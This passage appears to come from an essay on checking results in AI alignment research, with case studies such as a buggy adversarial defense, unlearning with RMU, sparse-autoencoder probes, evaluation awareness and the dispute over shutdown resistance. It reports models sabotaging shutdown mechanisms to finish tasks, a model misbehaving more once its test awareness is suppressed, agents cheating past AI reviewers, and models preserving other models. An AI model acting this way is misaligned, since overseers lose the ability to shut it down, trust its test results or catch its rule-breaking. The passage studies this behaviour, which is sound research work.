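The experiment also used AI reviewers. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which the system froze so that the agent couldn't revise it later. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected the code if it didn't match the paper. These reviewers can catch broken rules, but the 39 cases include only the cheating that the final monitor noticed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A confound doesn't break any rules,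 so success at catching cheating is little evidence of whether an AI reviewer would notice one. Reiter points to automated tools that can already find errors such as incorrect references, but that is a much easier task.

One of the experiment's automatic checks also had little statistical power. It rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general tasks, and the best method for each of the ten problems passed. But with only 200 test prompts, the check couldn't reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Ten drops out of ten would be very unlikely if the methods did no harm, so the pattern across cases was more informative than the ten passes.

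### The costs of checking

Checks take time away from new experiments, and some supervisors put great weight on speed. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) lists what he looks for in a collaborator and gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45 percentage points for implementation speed alone. Checking results has no category of its own. Perez says his weights are for experimental work on language models and exclude interpretability, the area Nanda's rule fits best.

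Perez and Nanda disagree less than the weights suggest. Perez values fast experiments because they reduce uncertainty quickly, and he counts a failed experiment as a win if the team learns from it. Reading examples and shuffling labels fit that approach well. His advice is riskier where he describes strong researchers as people who can make a number go up when they try, because a team with that goal has little reason to look for the bug that raised the number.

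Faster tests are also less precise. Perez suggests shrinking slow tests to 1,000 or even 300 examples. With 300, the margin of error on the probe's 97% is about 2 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from a text-only classifier at 65% but not from one at 96%.

Chan recommends quick sanity checks, but he also describes how people take them too far. Someone plans to look at the data for five minutes, and three hours later is building a system to have an AI classify every variable. He also tells researchers to ask "why" one more time than they normally would. If the probe works because the model represents deception in its middle layers, why does the model represent it there, and why does the probe fail on sales conversations? But every answer raises several new questions, and people who pursue them all never publish. Persistent questioning can also make a new collaborator feel distrusted.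 Chan usually stops after two rounds for a blog post and three for the central idea of a paper. He would focus on questions whose answers could change the main conclusion.

Nanda's worry that too much doubt stifles exploration applies mostly to time-consuming checks. An hour of reading won't stop a team from pursuing a promising hunch, but re-implementing every hunch from scratch will leave time for very few.

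### Matching the effort to the claim

A check is worth running if the chance that it exposes an error, multiplied by the time that error would otherwise waste, exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose reading examples takes two hours and has a 10% chance of exposing a serious error. It is worth doing if the error would waste more than 20 hours, as it would in almost any project. A re-implementation that takes two weeks and has the same chance of exposing the error is worth doing only if the error would waste more than 20 weeks. An error is unlikely to waste that much time while the result is just a hunch, but it quite possibly would once other teams start building on the probe.

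Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so a rough schedule is more practical. For the probe, it might look like this:

| What depends on the probe | Checks to finish first |
|---|---|
| The team's next experiment | Read random examples and shuffle the labels |
| A blog post or an internal talk | Also try a text-only classifier, a random model and new topics |
| The main claim of a paper | Also run ablations and have someone re-implement the experiment |
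| A company's system for catching deception | Also test at realistic rates of deception and invite outsiders to fool the probe |

The team can stop at any row as long as it claims only what the completed checks support. After the checks in the first row, it has good reason to keep working on the probe, but it should tell other people only that the probe separates honest from deceptive answers in this dataset.

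## Alignment results that failed a later check

Checks like these have overturned several published results, and researchers ran some of these checks on their own work. In most of the cases below, part of the original finding survived.

### Coding errors

The clearest coding error comes from AI security, a neighboring field. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Sabre, a defense that a leading security conference accepted in 2024, filters each image before classification. Its developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the strongest earlier defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced Sabre's apparent strength to one line of evaluation code. When he corrected that line and reran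 the test, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 0%.

Researchers test their defenses by attacking them, usually with a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. If a filter has no usable gradient, they substitute an estimate. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with a much less useful estimate. The weakened attacks failed, which made Sabre look stronger than it was.

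Some of the published numbers should have prompted a search for the error. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 84% without an attack and as high as 96% under attack. In another test, accuracy stayed near 93% even though the attacker could change each pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture solid gray.

Sabre's developers replied that the filter also removes noise from ordinary inputs, which would explain why accuracy rose under attack. They said they had added the estimate to make sure that a gradient existed. They acknowledged that Carlini's correction reduced accuracy to 0%, and they released three revised versions of the code, but he broke each one. One version still kept some protection on handwritten digits because it rounded every pixel to black or white. Attacks on it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 13% in earlier research that used the rounding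 alone.

A bug can also improve a method. Anthropic studies its Claude models with sparse autoencoders, but many of an autoencoder's features can end up "dead", meaning that they almost never activate. Anthropic's researchers tried to revive them with an extra training signal called ghost grads. In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Tom Conerly reported that a bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so all of them received the extra signal. When the team ran the training without the bug, the training loss, a measure of error, was worse.

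Conerly wrote that ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. By March, after bug fixes and other changes, Anthropic no longer saw a meaningful benefit. It later left ghost grads out of its training recipe because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. The original improvement may have been real, but it seems to have depended on training problems that the team then solved in other ways.

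### Missing controls and weak baselines

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure language models' knowledge that could help someone build weapons. It also introduced CUT, a training method meant to make models forget this knowledge and so score lower on the questions. CUT used a steering vector to push a model's activations on hazardous text in a "novice-like" direction. This suggested the appealing explanation that the model now processed the subject as a beginner would.

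After releasing CUT, the researchers ran more ablations and found that the direction didn't matter. The method worked because it made the activations larger. They replaced it with RMU, which pushes activations toward a random vector of the same length, and it performed just as well. RMU trains the model to make this sum small:

‖h(t) − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on ordinary text

Here h(t) is the model's activation at one layer for a token t (a word or part of a word), and h₀(t) is the corresponding activation in the original model. The random direction u stays fixed during training, c sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. The researchers' experiments suggest that later layers have trouble processing the enlarged activations.

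RMU's effect held up even though the explanation for it failed. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would get 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU was less precise than those numbers suggest, because accuracy on ordinary virology questions also dropped, from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning a treated model on text about hacking restored its cybersecurity score, but this doesn't show whether the knowledge had been there all along, since the model may have relearned it from the new text.

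The researchers who made this claim ran the missing control themselves, using a random vector. Outside researchers corrected the next claim. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's features did slightly better than probes trained on raw activations. This is plausible because, if each feature stands for one concept, a probe should need fewer examples to find the right feature.

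*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), a MATS project with Nanda as the main senior author, tested the idea on 113 datasets, whereas Anthropic's finding came from one. The tasks included recognizing front-page headlines, and the baselines were five ordinary kinds of probe. For each dataset, the team picked the best probe using one set of examples and scored it on another. They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options raised the scores.

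With plenty of data, adding autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average score. They didn't help when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other, and they did no better than an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. One feature scored 0.99 at picking out English sentences containing "living room", where guessing would score 0.5, but it scored 0.64 on French translations of those sentences.

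Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak baseline can make a method look good. When all their probes used only the activations for the last token of each text, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the team let the autoencoder probes use every token, as Anthropic had done, but kept the ordinary probes on the last token, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also got an effective way to use every token. Anthropic had given its baseline every token too, but by a method that worked poorly when Kantamneni's team tried it.

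The researchers also had to revise some of their own conclusions. An autoencoder feature that responded to bad grammar led them to many mislabeled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. Another feature, which responded to punctuation, showed them that the AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space. Both findings looked like good evidence that autoencoders help people understand their data, but the team later found the same problems using ordinary probes.

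Autoencoders kept some advantages. The grammar feature classified the mislabeled sentences considerably better than the ordinary probe did, and researchers can often look up an existing description of a feature. The study also didn't prove Anthropic's original measurement wrong, because Kantamneni's team didn't have the dataset, which could be one of the few where autoencoder probes do better. The evidence counts against a general advantage for autoencoders in probing, and the researchers explicitly leave open whether autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

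Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has described dropping a steering method for a similar reason, when prompting improved.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation and record whether it misbehaves. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, its score may not reflect how it behaves otherwise. In a set of misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

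The 0% was an accurate count of what the model did in the tests, but it was too optimistic as an estimate of what the model would do elsewhere. The 8% may also mislead, because suppressing a concept alters the model's activations, and a large alteration can change behavior in unrelated ways. The increase is evidence about test awareness only insofar as random changes of the same size have less effect. The explanation of CUT failed the same comparison. Even with its test awareness suppressed, the model behaved well in about 92% of cases.

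### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working, sometimes even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was self-preservation.

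In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a more mundane explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They suspected that the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority, since the model couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 trials of each version.

| Version of the experiment | Trials in which the model complied at once |
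|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, including attempts to save results or submit answers early. The 7% therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials.

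The model's written reasoning was consistent with the more mundane explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which resisted shutdown in any of its 500 trials.

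Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. It concludes that this environment doesn't provide much evidence of a survival drive because the model's behavior depends too heavily on wording. A mild preference for survival remains possible.

Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behavior to a survival drive. Its researchers also think the models resist largely because they are trying to complete the task, so they don't regard Google DeepMind's result as a refutation. The two groups disagree about how much clear instructions reduce resistance. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of increasingly forceful instructions, the strongest of which told models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction."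 Resistance fell but didn't disappear. Palisade found that Google DeepMind's wording didn't eliminate it in every model either. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's instructions in its own environment and found them less effective than the ones it had written.

Palisade's researchers also argue that finding a prompt that stops the behavior shows little, because there are so many possible prompts that someone who keeps looking can find one to remove almost any particular behavior. They accept that experiments like theirs have the same problem, and that readers are right to ask how many setups a team tried before it got a striking result. They say theirs came from about the second thing they tried. Google DeepMind's wording also took several attempts, which is one reason its success on two OpenAI models matters, because the team had developed the wording on Gemini.

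Palisade's much larger follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often this happened varied greatly between models. As Google DeepMind had found, the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown also mattered. But models were less likely to obey when that instruction was in the system prompt. Developers usually put their most authoritative instructions there, so confusion about priorities doesn't easily explain this result.

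Both teams now favor the explanation that the model was trying to complete its task, and much of the remaining argument is about how worrying that is. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that "ambiguity" misses the point, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal and safety researchers have long expected capable systems to work this out and act on it. The commenter added that an explicit instruction can block one such behavior, but nobody can list them all in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that a model can reason this way about a particular task without having a general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher no longer counts the experiment as evidence of such a tendency.

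The evidence that models act out of self-preservation is therefore much weaker than it first looked, but the finding that they sometimes interfere with a shutdown to finish a task has held up. Google DeepMind calls such interference a legitimate concern, though it thinks the results point more to accidents caused by unclear instructions than to models with goals of their own.

A newer result raises a similar question. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, or even "AI solidarity", but the models could also be reproducing patterns from human writing. Telling the models clearly which instruction takes priority would be a useful check here too.

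### How many were bugs

Two of the six cases, Sabre and ghost grads, involved a coding bug. Only Sabre's bug produced an exciting published result, and its developers had added the faulty line on purpose without recognizing what it did to the test. The other four results could have failed even if the code had been perfect. To find the problem, someone had to try a random vector, strengthen a baseline, suppress the model's awareness of the test or rewrite an instruction.

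These cases are hand-picked, so they can't give a failure rate. They leave out results that passed every check and false results that nobody has checked. The mix of errors may also be misleading, because researchers who find a bug before publication usually fix it.
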